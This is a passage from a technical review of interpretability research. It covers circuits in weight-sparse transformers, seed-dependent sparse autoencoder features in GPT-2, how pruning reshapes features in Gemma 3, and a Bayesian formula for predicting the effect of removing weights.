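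A circuit that can do the task alone is sufficient, but it may not be necessary, because the rest of the model might do the task equally well. The researchers therefore switched off the circuit's few units and left everything else intact, and performance fell sharply. So the circuits were also necessary, at least for these simple tasks. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding connections, so its size depends on how much accuracy they require.

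The same work connects sparse models to existing dense ones through "bridges", linear maps that translate activations between the two. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers can still predict text well. Studying the sparse model might then explain something about the dense one, although good predictions do not prove that the two models compute them in the same way.

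*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It covers a sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters for comparison. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense models. The share among nonzero weights is more informative than the share among all weights, which is bound to be high in a very sparse model because zeros are trivial to explain. One weight can do different things in different circuits, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may fail on another.

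Each of these models is a single non-Bayesian network whose sparsity the researchers chose, so its zeros don't give the probability that a weight is in use. Interpretations of such circuits also vary between random seeds, more for the connections between attention heads than for the heads themselves.

### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders are another popular way to interpret language models. They rewrite a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to describe each one in words. Because the dictionary is learned, we can ask, as with a learned mask, whether another training run would find the same features.

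Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. Features from two runs counted as the same if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Much longer training only reduced the share of these unstable features to about 8%.

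The unstable features together spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. In a plane, for example, one run might choose directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135. Both pairs can describe every point in the plane, but nobody could confidently match the directions in one pair to those in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on data generated from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

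Similarly, in Kobialka and colleagues' Bayesian networks, combinations of weights contained more information than single weights. In both cases, a reader can look for the subspace or the combination instead of labeling its individual parts.

In the removal test, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of the next word much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. In a control GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, automatic descriptions of features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared across runs. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real.

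Some autoencoders agree better across runs than others because they fit the activations less well. Autoencoders with a simple penalty on activity had 81% stable features, compared with 52% for the main type at about the same sparsity, but they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Comparing runs at equal accuracy avoids rewarding a method for a poorer fit. Gerasimov and colleagues improved agreement without losing much accuracy by collecting features from several runs and building a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often.

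#### What pruning does to features

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained autoencoders on three language models with one or two billion parameters, before and after pruning. They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, 67% of the original features had a match after pruning with Wanda, and 52% after magnitude pruning. At 60% sparsity, the figures were 17% and 1%.

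However, only 1 to 4% of features matched between two autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues trained on the same model with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues probably found much higher agreement because they trained their autoencoders for longer, on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) by default, compared with 1.5 million. A stricter matching rule is unlikely to explain the gap, because requiring one-to-one matches hardly changed Gerasimov and colleagues' results.

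Borobia and colleagues found far more feature matches between dense and pruned models than between seeds, and argue from this that the matches reflect real effects of pruning. But they trained the pruned model's autoencoder with the same seed as the dense model's. If both autoencoders started from the same random weights, many features could match because of that shared start, just as masks from runs with partly fixed randomness did. This might also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 to 30% sparsity, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. A feature that seldom activates gets few updates in training and may stay close to where it started. Matching the dense model's features to those from a pruned model's autoencoder trained with a different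 seed would distinguish between the two explanations.

Surviving features were no more important to the models' output. Borobia and colleagues switched off the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and the effect on the predicted next word was about the same for both groups. An autoencoder's features can also remain recognisable in a model that can hardly predict text. When Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, yet a published autoencoder left only 2.4% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% for the dense model.

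### Predicting the effect of removal

A sampler with exact zeros can predict what happens when someone removes a set $S$ of weights. As in Bayesian model reduction, the change in the evidence is a ratio of the posterior to the prior, both taken at zero:

$$\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_S=0)}{p(\mathcal D)}=\frac{P(\theta_S=0\mid\mathcal D)}{P(\theta_S=0)}.$$

The numerator on the right is the share of draws in which all the weights in $S$ are zero, and the denominator is the same probability under the prior. If a weight is zero in 71% of draws and its prior probability of being zero is 90%, removing it multiplies the evidence by 0.79, a small loss. If it is zero in 0.6% of draws under the same prior, removing it divides the evidence by 150.

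The inclusion probabilities of individual weights don't show whether the weights can be removed together. Suppose two inputs carry the same information, and each has a single weight that is zero in half the draws, but both weights are zero in only 0.1% of draws. Removing either weight alone multiplies the evidence by 0.56, while removing both divides it by 810.

The formula assumes that the other weights can adjust to the removal. To test it, a sticky sampler can hold the named weights at zero for a whole run by never letting them thaw. The test error should then rise more than in a run that freezes at zero an equally large random set of kept weights from the same layers. Setting the named weights to zero in existing draws instead tests how much those particular networks rely on them. The remaining weights cannot adjust, but even without adjusting they may make up for part of the loss, as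 they did in the smaller Pythia model.

Neither the sticky-sampler experiments nor those with Dirichlet priors include a removal test of this kind. Such a test would not take long on a small network, since Arnstad and colleagues' sampler took about 30 minutes per run on a laptop for the small regression networks.
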